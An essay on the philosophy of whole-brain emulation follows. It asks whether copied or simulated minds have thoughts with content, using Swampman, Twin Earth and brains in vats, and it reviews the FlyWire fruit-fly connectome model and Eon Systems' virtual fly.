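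*What really lives in the swamp?*, a recent paper in *Philosophy of Science*, grants that Swampman can't be an example of a system with representations, but argues that he can still show how scientific explanations work. Suppose a physics student thinks that quantum experiments need a conscious observer. A teacher could ask her to imagine a laboratory in a universe without any conscious beings. If the usual explanations succeed there in the same way, they don't depend on consciousness. The paper compares this to research in which scientists disable part of an animal's brain and find that the animal can still do a task. The Swampman case removes history in the same way. If a psychologist could explain how Swampman finds Davidson's house exactly as she would explain how Davidson finds it, her explanation doesn't depend on history.

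This is a better use of Swampman, because it doesn't assume that he has thoughts. Teleosemanticists can reply that some explanations do need history. A neurologist who says that a patient's face recognition has broken down implies that it had a function, and on their view nothing in Swampman has one. But this reply fails if a breakdown can be defined without history, for instance as a change that makes it harder for the whole system to keep going.

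### Damaged scans and random brains

Real scans would contain damage, and software would have to fill the gaps. The following cases are also a reconstruction. Suppose a tear in a slice of the woman's brain destroys the connection between her concept of her sister and her concept of Lisbon. If the software restores the connection from her memories of looking up flights, the repair still depends on what she believed. If it instead picks at random from the cities she knows and happens to pick Lisbon, the result is identical to a perfect scan, but it would have been the same if she had connected her sister with Oslo.

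The emulation's thought could still be about her sister and Lisbon, because the scanner copied both concepts and the software guessed only the link between them. The emulation would have a true belief, but it wouldn't remember where her sister lives. If the software had picked Oslo, the emulation would have a false belief about the same sister. The loss would be greater if the tear had destroyed the concept of Lisbon and the software had filled the gap with random connections. Even if these matched the lost ones perfectly, there would be little reason to say the new concept was about Lisbon.

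A whole-brain pattern generated at random would be the software equivalent of Swampman. If it consisted of only 10¹⁴ on-off settings, the chance of matching the woman's brain would be one in a number with about 30 trillion digits. But if engineers generated patterns and kept the one that matched her scan, the result would count as a copy, because they would have kept a different pattern if her brain had been different.

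| Origin of the emulation's answer, "Lisbon" | Its answer if the woman had believed "Oslo" | What the answer is about at first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful scan | "Oslo" | Lisbon, if copying passes on functions |
| Copied concepts with a guessed link | "Lisbon" | Lisbon, on the same condition, but it isn't a memory |
| Concept of Lisbon filled in at random | "Lisbon" | Probably nothing definite |
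| Whole brain generated at random | "Lisbon" | Nothing |

All four emulations could run on the same computer and give the same answer. On theories that base content on history, then, whether an emulation is thinking about Lisbon depends on the causal route by which the pattern got into the computer, not on the substrate.

Lalor thinks that even a being with the wrong history could soon acquire mental content. He agrees with Millikan that a structure has content only if there is the right kind of causal reason for its continued presence, but he thinks feedback from the world can supply that reason almost at once. Suppose Swampman appears with his hand about to wave away a fly. If there is no fly, he will stop. If there is one, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving, and this feedback reinforces the states that control his hand. Lalor says those states are now about the fly. Swampman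 gains content piece by piece in this way, and he could begin to think about beech trees by asking a passer-by where to find one.

If Lalor is right, the random brain could start to have thoughts about Lisbon as soon as it looked up a flight there. A faithful emulation could do the same even if copying passed on no content. But if the woman remembered a toy she lost as a child, and no other trace of the toy exists, the emulation could get no feedback about it. Its apparent memory could then be about the toy only if the scan had passed on its content.

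## An emulation living in a simulated world

Lalor argued that feedback from the world could quickly give a newly made mind something to think about. But an emulation's feedback might come from software. Sandberg and Bostrom describe one arrangement in which the emulation has a simulated body in simulated surroundings. Suppose the woman whose sister lives in Lisbon wakes after the scan in a simulated copy of her house, and nobody tells her that it is simulated. A simulated pipe has burst overnight, and she thinks, "There is water on the floor," although there is no physical water there.

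If the scan passed on the content of her old thoughts and only her surroundings have changed, her thought about the floor seems to be false. It is less clear whether the same thought would be false thirty years later.

### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Externalism about content is the view that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history. The best-known argument for it is Putnam's. *The meaning of 'meaning'* (Putnam, 1975) describes an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, which is just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. XYZ looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and in 1750 no chemist on either planet could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth might have had the same feelings and the same words running through their heads. Yet Putnam thinks Oscar's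 word "water" applied only to H₂O and his double's only to XYZ.

Putnam's reason is that someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means that other things are water if they are the same liquid as this. Whether they are the same liquid depends on what they are made of, which scientists may take centuries to discover. If Oscar had visited Twin Earth and called XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, though nobody could have shown him his mistake. Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". He adds that he can't tell an elm from a beech, and his concepts of the two trees are exactly the same, but his word "elm" still refers to elms, as it does for everybody else.

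Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, describes a man with many true beliefs about his arthritis, for example that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. He also believes it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagines that the man's body, his experiences and the words he heard had been the same up to that appointment, but that doctors and dictionaries had used "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. The word would have had a different meaning, and the man would never have had a belief about arthritis.

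The real patient gave up his belief instead of telling the doctor that he meant something else by "arthritis." This is evidence against the objection that he had his own private idea of arthritis all along.

Putnam's example works better for emulations than for people. Human bodies are mostly water, so Oscar couldn't have an exact double on Twin Earth, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) sets aside. But two computers could run the same emulation in the same steps, one connected to a camera on Earth and the other to a camera on Twin Earth. If Putnam is right, one emulation would be thinking about water and the other about XYZ. Externalists can therefore agree with Searle that a program doesn't determine what a system's thoughts are about. But they would say the same about what happens inside a brain, and they look for the missing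 factor in the system's surroundings rather than its hardware.

### A brain that has always been in a vat

In a book published in 1981, Putnam, in *Brains in a vat*, considered creatures that have never had any contact with the ordinary world. He imagined that all thinking beings have always been brains in a vat, with a computer supplying their experiences, and asked whether they could think that they were brains in a vat. His argument runs roughly as follows:

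1. A thought can be about vats only if the thinker has a suitable causal connection with vats.
2. The brains have never seen or touched a vat. What prompts their word "vat" is the part of the program that makes them seem to see vats.
3. So when one of them thinks "I am a brain in a vat", the thought is at most about simulated vats.
4. It isn't a brain in a simulated vat, because in the simulation it has a body and walks about.
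5. So its thought is false.

Putnam supports the first step by imagining a planet without trees, where a passing spaceship drops a picture of one. Someone there who looks at the picture might form exactly the same mental image that a person on Earth has of a tree. Putnam thinks the viewer's image wouldn't be an image of a tree, because nothing connects the viewer with trees.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brain in a Vat Argument* says it is far from clear what the argument proves. To conclude that he isn't in a vat, a person seems to need to know that by "vat" he means real vats, and a sceptic will doubt that too. But the argument could still be right about what a lifelong vat brain can think. An emulated baby who grew up in the simulated house without outside contact would be in the same position. The woman isn't, because she used computers for years before the scan. On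 her first morning she could correctly suspect that she was in a simulation.

### The first day, a year and thirty years

Philosophers have discussed a similar case in which someone unknowingly moves from Earth to Twin Earth. According to PhilPapers' *Externalism and Slow Switching*, his word "water" intuitively still refers to H₂O just after the move, but externalists often say that it comes to refer to XYZ over time. On this view, the woman's first thought about the floor is false, as it would be if the liquid there were gin.

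Ludwig describes another possible view, synchronic externalism, on which content depends on a person's dispositions and present surroundings. The meaning of her words might then change as soon as she woke. This is hard to believe, because her thoughts would immediately be about whatever the engineers connected her to, which would make her almost impossible to fool.

If reference changes gradually, it is unclear what an emulated woman's concept of water refers to after a year in a simulated house. Suppose a concept refers to whatever has caused most of the thinker's uses of it. If she was scanned at forty, the change would then take about forty more years, and after thirty she would still be thinking about H₂O. If recent causes count for more, a year might be enough. The relevant time is presumably the time she experiences, and an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain would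 experience thirty years in about eleven days.

The change is also less likely if she can telephone people outside the simulation, since their use of the word would help keep its meaning fixed, as the doctor's did for Burge's patient. Her words might not all change meaning at the same time, since she sees the floor every day but a burst pipe only once in ten years.

In *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989), Paul Boghossian describes two ways such a change could end. The traveller might have both the old and the new concepts, or the new ones might replace the old. Suppose the new concepts replace the woman's old ones, and that she saw water on her parents' kitchen floor when she was six. She now has only the concept of simulated water, so her memory has become a false belief that there was simulated water on that floor. If "computer" has changed in the same way, "I am running on a computer"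 now means that she is running on something like the simulated laptop on her desk. After thirty years she can no longer have the true thought about what she is running on, which she could have worked out in her first week.

More plausibly, she would have both concepts. Her childhood memory could still be about real water because real water caused it, while her thoughts about the burst pipe would be about whatever is in the simulated house. But she would use one word for both and notice no difference.

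### Whether she could tell

Boghossian argues that if content depends on relations to things outside the mind, people can't discover it by introspection, because introspection doesn't reveal those relations. He rejects a quick version of this argument, which says that nobody knows she is thinking about water unless she can rule out that she is thinking about XYZ. A person can know by looking that he is holding a dime without ruling out every imaginable counterfeit. Such possibilities can normally be ignored because they are far-fetched, but the possibility of thinking about XYZ is a realistic one for someone who has actually moved between two worlds.

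Boghossian adds an argument from memory. Suppose the new concept has replaced the old one, and somebody asks the woman whether she used to think about a different substance that was like water. She will wrongly say no. Yet she doesn't seem to have forgotten anything, so if she had known what she was thinking at the time, she should still know it. He suggests that perhaps she never knew.

Burge defends self-knowledge by arguing that a thought like "I am thinking that there is water on the floor" contains the thought it is about. Whatever "water" means, it means the same in both, so the thinker can't be wrong about what she is thinking. Boghossian doesn't count this automatic success as knowledge. Jackman reports in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that many philosophers accept that switching between environments would undermine self-knowledge in cases where it actually happens.

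The memory argument has a weak step, because people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. If a town swaps the names of two streets overnight, residents still remember the old map, but their directions are now wrong. The woman may therefore have known what she meant on the first day. Boghossian treats his sceptical conclusion as a paradox and doesn't believe that people don't know their own thoughts. But according to *Content and Justification*, a review of his collected papers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he still thinks nobody has satisfactorily explained how people know their own thoughts if externalism is true.

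For the emulation, it matters more that she couldn't detect the change in meaning. If she says after thirty years that she still means the same thing by "water", her report is no evidence that she does. Ordinary emigrants may undergo a similar change. British and American English swap the words "chicory" and "endive", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, so a British woman who can't tell the two leaves apart could move to New York and gradually come to mean the other leaf by "chicory". She could find out by asking a greengrocer, but the emulation can't check in this way because she is isolated and has nobody to ask.

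### What is on the simulated floor

One possible answer is that her thoughts about water in the house are false and remain so. On Putnam's account, "water" refers to a substance because the samples are the same liquid. The simulation might use one routine for tap water, another for rain and a moving picture for the sea. These would share only their appearance and behavior, so there might be no new substance for her word to refer to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case called Dry Earth, which has holograms that look like water wherever Earth has water. Intuitively, people there use "water" for something that doesn't exist. A theory that bases content on inherited function might also leave her thoughts false, since the function of her concept of water was to guide her to real water.

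Chalmers gives the best-known case for the opposite answer in his 2022 book *Reality+*, where he argues that simulated objects are real digital objects, made of bits in a computer. The simulated water has real effects, such as making the simulated floor slippery and causing the woman to fetch a mop. A data structure in the computer produces these effects, so he identifies the simulated water with that data structure. He doesn't claim that it is H₂O, but he thinks that for someone who has always lived in a simulation, "water" refers to the digital kind, and most beliefs about it are true. He accepts that a person connected only yesterday would be wrong about much of what is around her. If the woman's words have changed what they refer to after thirty years, though, her thought about the floor could be true.

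Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman, in *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2019), reply that virtual objects are fictional. The data structures exist, but they are like a stick that a child uses as a sword. The water exists only in the fiction that the computer helps to create, just as the sword exists only in the child's game. This is a good description of someone who puts on a headset for an hour. It fits the woman less well, because she believes the floor is wet and plans her morning around it, rather than imagining it or playing a game. A more serious difficulty for Chalmers is that a simplified simulation may contain nothing that corresponds to the puddle, only instructions for what she sees and feels when she approaches it.

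Other philosophers think that part of her thought's content never changed. They call this part narrow content, and it depends only on what goes on inside the thinker. On one version, it is a function that takes an environment as input and gives the ordinary content as output. For "water", the function gives H₂O on Earth, XYZ on Twin Earth, and digital water or nothing in the simulated house. The woman could have had the same function before the scan and thirty years after it, which would help explain why she fetches a mop in every case.

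Tappenden (2016), in *Against Semantic Externalism and Zombies*, goes further and argues that nothing outside the head affects content. Suppose there are two kinds of electron, with different inner parts that nobody has detected, and only one kind exists in our region of the universe. Brains would work the same way with either kind. Tappenden argues that one theory, on which the brain works by correcting its predictions, requires content to be fixed inside the brain. If so, the undetected difference between electrons couldn't affect what people think about them. To defend this, he has to say that people with exactly matching brains share a single mind, which he admits is counterintuitive.

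The more modest version avoids this problem, but a function from environments to contents isn't itself about water or anything else. It also doesn't clearly determine what the woman's thoughts are about, because she has lived in two environments. Its input would have to include how long she spent in each and in what order, and nobody has worked out how much those should count.

### Cameras, limbs and surroundings

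Engineers could avoid the simulated house by giving the emulation a robot body, so that real water on a real floor caused her thoughts. Researchers at Yale had already proposed to Searle that a computer might understand if it controlled a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. He first pointed out that those who make this robot reply tacitly concede that thinking isn't only a matter of manipulating symbols, since they add causal relations with the world. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some that he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know this, so to him they are only more symbols. He gives the same answer to the combination reply, in which the robot also has a simulated human brain.

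A functionalist who is also an externalist has two reasons to reject this answer. As a functionalist, she considers the man one working part of the robot, so his ignorance is no more relevant than a neuron's. As an externalist, she denies that thinkers must know about the causal connections that give their thoughts content. Oscar thought about water without knowing that it was H₂O, and people thought about lakes long before anyone knew how eyes send signals to the brain. If they had needed to know about those connections first, they would have needed thoughts about them, and those thoughts would have needed content too.

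Neither externalism nor functionalism is enough alone. An externalist could hold that the robot's states are not beliefs and merely respond to water, as a float in a tank does. A functionalist could count them as beliefs but be unable to say which liquid they are about. Together the views imply that a state is a belief because of its functional role in the robot, and that it is about water because of the robot's interactions with water. Searle can still insist that all these causes might be present without any understanding. He also rejects externalism, so he thinks content depends on the brain's causal powers and not on its surroundings.

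Some philosophers think a mind needs more than a brain. On the embodied view, moving about is part of thinking, not just an aid to it. On the extended view, things outside the body, such as a phone, can be parts of the mind. Both views seem to count against moving a mind to new hardware, but Mandelbaum replies in *Everything and More* that they limit the hardware's environment, not the kind of hardware. A brain in a vat might not be able to think, but engineers who could copy a whole brain could surely add senses, limbs and objects to handle.

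Mandelbaum's reply is fair when applied to limbs, but particular objects may matter too. If the woman's address book was part of her memory, a scan of her brain missed some of her mind, and the engineers would have to copy the book as well. The reply also concerns what an emulation needs to think, and a simulated kitchen might meet that need while changing what her thoughts are about.

According to externalist functionalism, engineers could move the emulation from silicon to very different hardware without changing the content of her thoughts, as long as her inner organisation and her connections to the world stayed the same. But if they kept the same hardware and program, unplugged the robot's camera and connected her to the simulated house, she might eventually stop thinking about water.

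## The fruit fly brain run on a computer

Nobody has yet emulated the brain of a person or even a mouse. Researchers have come closest with the fruit fly, which can learn, navigate and court a mate with about 140,000 neurons. In 2024 one group published a map of an adult fly's brain and another published a working model based on it. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected the model to a simulated body and announced that it had uploaded a fly.

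### The map

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) presents the map, called FlyWire. It covers the brain of one adult female, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses between them. Earlier complete maps had covered only a worm with about 300 neurons and a fly larva with about 3,000. Another team had already sliced the brain and photographed the slices under an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and researchers and volunteers corrected its mistakes. Other programs located the synapses and predicted which neurotransmitter each neuron releases.

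FlyWire is incomplete even as a list of connections. Dorkenwald and colleagues estimate that the whole brain has about 130 million synapses, and fewer than half of them link two mapped neurons in FlyWire. Still, the map's strong connections and its number of cells of each type largely match those in an earlier map of part of the fly brain. This suggests that one fly's wiring is a fair guide to another's. The mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells, is an exception, because its main neurons vary a lot from fly to fly.

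### How the model neurons work

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, built their model from an earlier release of the map, with 127,400 neurons. They treat each one as a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. This is a standard simplification in which a cell adds up its input, gradually loses what it has added, and fires if it reaches a threshold. Each neuron has a voltage v and an input g, which follow these rules:

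- dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T, so the voltage drifts towards its resting value V₀ plus the current input.
- dg/dt = −g / τ, so the input dies away.
- When another neuron fires, g changes by 0.275 millivolts (mV) for each synapse from that neuron. It goes up if the other neuron is excitatory and down if it is inhibitory.

Every neuron rests at −52 mV and fires at −45 mV, so a resting neuron has to gain 7 mV to fire. After firing, it returns to −52 mV and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. Since T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5 milliseconds, a single incoming spike raises the voltage by at most about 16% of the jump in g. One spike can therefore make a resting neuron fire only if the sender has at least about 160 synapses onto it. Weaker inputs have to arrive close together and add up.

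| Part of the model | Where it came from |
| --- | --- |
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measured from the images |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits others | Predicted by software from the images |
| Resting voltage, threshold, delays and decay times | Earlier fly studies, with one value for all neurons |
| Effect of a single synapse | Chosen by the modellers, with one size for all synapses |

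Shiu and colleagues chose the last value so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80% of the maximum response in one feeding neuron. The model's response to sugar is therefore partly built in. Its predictions about other neurons are better evidence, and most of those predictions stayed the same when the modellers raised or lowered the value by 30%.

### From sugar to the proboscis

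A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis. Sugar-sensing neurons on its mouthparts and legs send signals into the brain, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. Shiu and colleagues simulated this by making the sugar-sensing neurons on one side fire at random moments, between 10 and 200 times a second, and recorded how the activity spread. At the lowest rate 45 neurons responded, and at the highest 455. When the sensory neurons fired 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection weights, it fired in only one of 100 runs.

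They then activated and silenced the responding neurons one at a time. In the model, 47 of these neurons could make MN9 fire without sugar. For 14 of the 47, silencing the neuron weakened MN9's response to sugar by at least a fifth.

To test such predictions, the researchers bred flies in which light switches on a chosen type of neuron, and tried 106 types. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. Its accuracy was about 95%, but predicting "no extension" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 types caused extension. The model found 10 of those 14, which is more impressive.

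Its best result concerned taste neurons called Ir94e, which earlier work had linked to attraction to low salt. The model predicted that they would discourage feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Both predictions held in live flies. Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91% were correct, or 84% if the screen of 106 neuron types is excluded.

The model's simplifications probably explain some of its failures. A neuron type called Phantom triggers feeding in live flies but not in the model. Phantom seems to work by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, but every model neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to switch off. The model also fails on Usnea, a neuron type that probably signals with neuropeptides, small proteins that the model ignores. Finally, the model assumes that glutamate always inhibits neurons, although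 in flies it can also excite them. If the modellers assume instead that it excites, bitter tastes no longer suppress feeding in the model.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, repeated the sugar test on the map of another female fly, using the same values for every neuron. MN9 fired only about twice a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times a second. Bitter input still suppressed MN9, and rewiring the network at random abolished the response. The path from sugar to MN9 therefore seems real, but the strength of the response differs between the maps. Shiu and colleagues had already warned that their firing rates were unlikely to be accurate. The model falls well short of Sandberg and Bostrom's standard, which requires an emulation's errors to be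 smaller than the brain's own noise.

### The virtual fly

In Eon's video, a virtual fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that events in the virtual world excite sensory neurons in Shiu's model, and that activity in a few selected output neurons controls the body. The brain model and the body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The body is NeuroMechFly, a simulation that other researchers had published.

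| On screen | From the brain model | Added by engineers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Walking | Activity in neurons linked to speed and turning | How much each neuron changes speed or direction, and all the leg movements |
| Cleaning | Touch neurons excite neurons known to trigger grooming | A signal for "virtual dust" and the brushing movements |
| Eating | Sugar-sensing neurons excite MN9 | A signal for contact with food and the movement that follows |

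Eon's engineers slightly modified NeuroMechFly's existing walking controllers, which imitate how real flies walk. They chose many of the links between brain and body by hand. The video also shows activity in the fly's visual system, which Eon describes as "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

The company's chief executive made a much stronger claim in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), calling the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". *Муха на экране*, an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, points out that the 91% comes from Shiu's tests of feeding and grooming circuits with no body attached, not from the virtual fly's behaviour. The article found no peer-reviewed paper on the combined system as of mid-October 2026.

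Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* makes the most damaging criticism, which is that a short script would produce much the same video. The script would only have to make the fly groom when dusty, eat on touching sugar and otherwise walk forward, because the body of Eon's fly has walking and grooming built in. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements, and Eon's fly has none of them. The model may be doing something interesting inside, but the video can't show whether it is.

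Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington made a similar point by experiment in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a simulation of a worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained a network to link the two. The virtual body walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga thinks a random network might also have worked in Eon's fly. The Transmitter says Eon used the same kind of training as Brunton, which doesn't match Eon's own account, but the objection also applies to hand-made links. Shiu, who now leads engineering at Eon, accepts that the fly isn't a full copy and says he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model".

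Minnick and colleagues compared the fly's mapped wiring with random wiring, which Eon's demonstration did not do. Their map includes the nerve cord, and they used fixed rules, without training, to connect it to the same kind of body. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. When they rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the fly reached 18%, so its success clearly depended partly on the wiring. But engineers still wrote the rules that turned motor activity into steps. Under those rules, stronger activity on one side turned the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it.

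### Is any of this about sugar?

In a living fly, sugar normally makes the sugar-sensing neurons fire. Shiu's model contains no sugar, so the researchers select the neurons that scientists have labelled as sugar-sensing and make them fire with a line of code. They could do exactly the same to study a fly whose sugar sensors misfire in an empty dish.

The label also depended on evidence from outside the map. Shiu and colleagues sorted the taste neurons by their connections and found separate groups. To confirm which group was for sugar and which for water, they looked at recordings from live flies, in which some of the next neurons in the pathway respond only to sugar. Someone with only the wiring might work out that both groups promote feeding, but it's hard to see how they could tell which one was for sugar. The three-neuron network raised the same problem, because its table of states didn't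 settle whether those states were about Lisbon or the temperature of a room.

A functionalist could look instead at the effects of the activity. It excites the feeding neuron MN9, and bitter input opposes it, as in a fly. But when Shiu and colleagues adjusted sugar and water to drive MN9 equally hard, sugar activated 377 neurons and water 391, with 250 activated by both. Activity in the shared neurons could at most mean that there is something worth swallowing, which is vague in the same way as the content of the frog's fly detector. The activity's role is also much simpler than in a fly, where hunger changes the response to sugar and tasting sugar affects circuits for memory. Shiu's model doesn't simulate hunger or store memories, and each run covers only one second.

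The sugar neurons in Eon's fly fire when its body touches virtual food, so an externalist could say that they represent virtual food. But if a programmer attached the same signal to a virtual pebble, the fly would try to eat the pebble, and it would do so every time because it can't get hungry or learn. Apart from what the programmers intended, nothing about the fly seems to make this a mistake. A theory that bases content on inherited function could still say that the copied circuit is for detecting sugar and has misfired.

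The model therefore has the causal path and a small part of the role. It mostly lacks a use for the information beyond triggering a movement. This seems to be due to the model's lack of detail rather than to its running on silicon, since a more detailed model could have hunger and learning too.

### What the map leaves out

Hunger may matter little in a one-second test of a reflex, but the woman's belief that her sister lives in Lisbon is a memory, and the scan has to preserve it. A connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong those synapses are, so modellers use the count as a rough substitute for strength. If learning about Lisbon strengthened some of her synapses without changing their number, the connectome would not show the change.

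It also omits electrical connections between neurons, which don't show up in FlyWire's images. Minnick and colleagues found that their model's escape signal stopped one step short of the muscles, because the last link in a real fly is partly electrical. The signal got through after they added a connection by hand.

Hormones and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole groups of neurons respond) are also missing. The Russian article cites Eva Marder's work on lobsters, in which such chemicals made one small network produce quite different activity. A wiring map therefore doesn't show which of several possible patterns of activity occurred in the animal.

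Minnick's model of the mushroom body shows how much such gaps can damage memory. In a real fly, an odour activates 5 to 10% of the cells there that encode smells. The model's wiring came from a careful map, but in the first version any odour activated about 68% of these cells, mostly the same ones, and they kept firing after the odour had gone. When the researchers trained the model on one odour, its response to another changed just as much. It learned mainly about the trained odour only after they reduced the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength. If the woman's emulation had a similar fault, her memories of Lisbon and Oslo might become mixed.

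Minnick's group knew which value to aim for because other scientists had measured how real flies respond to odours. Nobody will have such measurements for one woman's memory of a phone call. Modellers could borrow typical values from other people's brains for many features, but a belief about her sister depends on how her brain differs from theirs. The mushroom body's variability suggests that borrowing may work least well for learning circuits.

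Mistakes in tracing the wiring could also destroy memories. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, note that people who checked a wiring map of the fly larva found signs of missing synapses. They argue that if memories depend on connections, such gaps could erase or distort them, and the emulated person would seem to have amnesia for part of her past. Storing and retrieving memories, they add, also seems to involve making and replacing proteins inside cells, so an emulation may need to model some of this chemistry, particularly to keep learning. Andregg says that Eon's fly can't form long-term memories because nothing in its model changes the synapses. A woman emulated this way could answer "Lisbon" but would never learn that her sister had moved. Mandelbaum draws the stronger conclusion from such omissions that an emulation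 could lack beliefs altogether.

### Mouse and human brains

A mouse has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* compares two estimates for mapping them:

| | Wellcome Trust report, 2023 | Asimov Press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for checking by people | $100 million |
| Time | Up to 17 years | About 5 years |

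Most of the saving would come from cheaper proofreading, much of which Google software would do. The newer plan also uses a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can image it. Protein labels would give neurons different colours. The lower figures are a forecast, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain this way.

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,200 times as many as the mouse's. At the same cost per neuron, mapping it would cost more than $120 billion, though methods will presumably get cheaper before anyone tries. Asimov Press considers it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

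Computing power may be less of an obstacle than data. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had no map of a human brain's wiring. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan of one of the researchers, at a resolution about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron five to ten times fewer synapses than a real one has. Such a simulation could hardly contain that researcher's memories.

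An upload also needs more than a map. Preserving Hope predicts that even a true fly upload would take years of recording from single neurons, to learn how each type turns its inputs into outputs, and of checking models against the brain activity of moving flies. For a person, most of these recordings would have to come from other people's brains.

### How to test an emulation

Linssen and Koene assume that human emulation will be possible and ask how good an emulation has to be. Every improvement takes more resources. For instance, halving the time step of a simulation usually makes it more accurate but doubles the computation. They doubt that anyone can tell in advance which improvements are worth the extra resources, so they propose to decide by testing. One set of tests would measure activity in the simulated network, and another would measure how well the emulated person performs a wide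 range of skills. Fidelity would be how closely the emulation's behaviour matches that of the original person, or of typical brains. Builders would then look for the highest fidelity they can reach with the resources they have.

Linssen and Koene want legal and ethical standards to include a minimum set of such tests. After Eon's announcement, Carboncopies, the foundation where they both work, called for clear definitions and agreed criteria for success. Linssen and Koene admit that one overall score is hard to define, because people would have to decide, for example, how many lost memories are as bad as a slight loss of reasoning ability.

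The testers' choice of comparison matters a great deal for the woman, because an emulation could match a typical brain on every skill without knowing where her sister lives. To compare the emulation with her, they would have to test her before the scan destroys her brain, and they could check only the memories they had thought to ask about.

A correct answer about Lisbon wouldn't be enough either, because an address book could supply it. The testers could tell the emulation that her sister has moved to Oslo and see whether it looks up different flights. Minnick's model passes a very simple test of this kind, because after training it turns away from an odour it used to approach.

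## An emulation without feelings

Suppose the woman's emulation passes every behavioural test but has no phenomenal consciousness. When the testers ask about her sister, it says how much it misses her and looks up flights to Lisbon, but it feels no affection when it mentions her and no disappointment when the flights are full. It acts as if it believes the sister lives in Lisbon and wants to see her. Philosophers disagree about whether anything could believe or want without feeling.

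In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum argues that an emulation might do neither. He has in mind an emulation that copies only a person's connectome. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A connectome leaves out much of the brain's biology, such as hormones and the chemicals that adjust how neurons work.
2. Consciousness may depend on this biology.
3. So an emulation that copies only the connectome may feel nothing.
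4. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way.
5. So the emulation may want nothing.
6. On many theories, nothing has beliefs unless it also has wants, because part of what makes a state a belief is that it combines with wants to cause action.
7. So the emulation may have no beliefs.

He adds a "more exotic" argument that links feeling directly to belief. Evidence against a belief hurts the person who holds it, who often responds by becoming more confident of it. Some researchers think this reaction is part of what makes a state a belief, so a state wouldn't be a belief if evidence against it could never hurt. This seems too strong, because someone who believed that a shop closed at six may not mind at all when she learns that it closes at five.

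### Does consciousness need biology?

The second step depends on what makes a state conscious, and Mandelbaum compares three theories. According to the higher-order thought theory, a state is conscious when the thinker has a thought about it. According to the global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning, speech and movement. Both theories define consciousness by what states do, so under either one a good enough emulation would be conscious. According to the biological theory, which Ned Block has defended, consciousness depends on the brain's particular machinery, including how it passes information between electrical and chemical signals.

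Block's best-known evidence comes from an experiment that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. Without a signal, they could report only three or four of the twelve. If he signalled one row after the letters had disappeared, they could report three or four letters from that row, whichever it was. Block infers that people consciously see all twelve letters but can use only a few of them in reasoning and speech. If he is right, being conscious isn't the same as being available to those processes, and the global workspace theory is false.

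A defender of that theory can reply that every letter was available, since people could have reported it if Sperling had signalled its row. Even if Block is right about the letters, it doesn't follow that consciousness needs living tissue. The visual system must briefly store some trace of the letters, or the signal would come too late to help. An emulation would copy this store, and consciousness might depend on what the store does rather than what it is made of. Block also points out that nobody can explain how a pattern of brain activity could be an experience of red. Mandelbaum doesn't see how this helps the biological theory, which can't explain it either.

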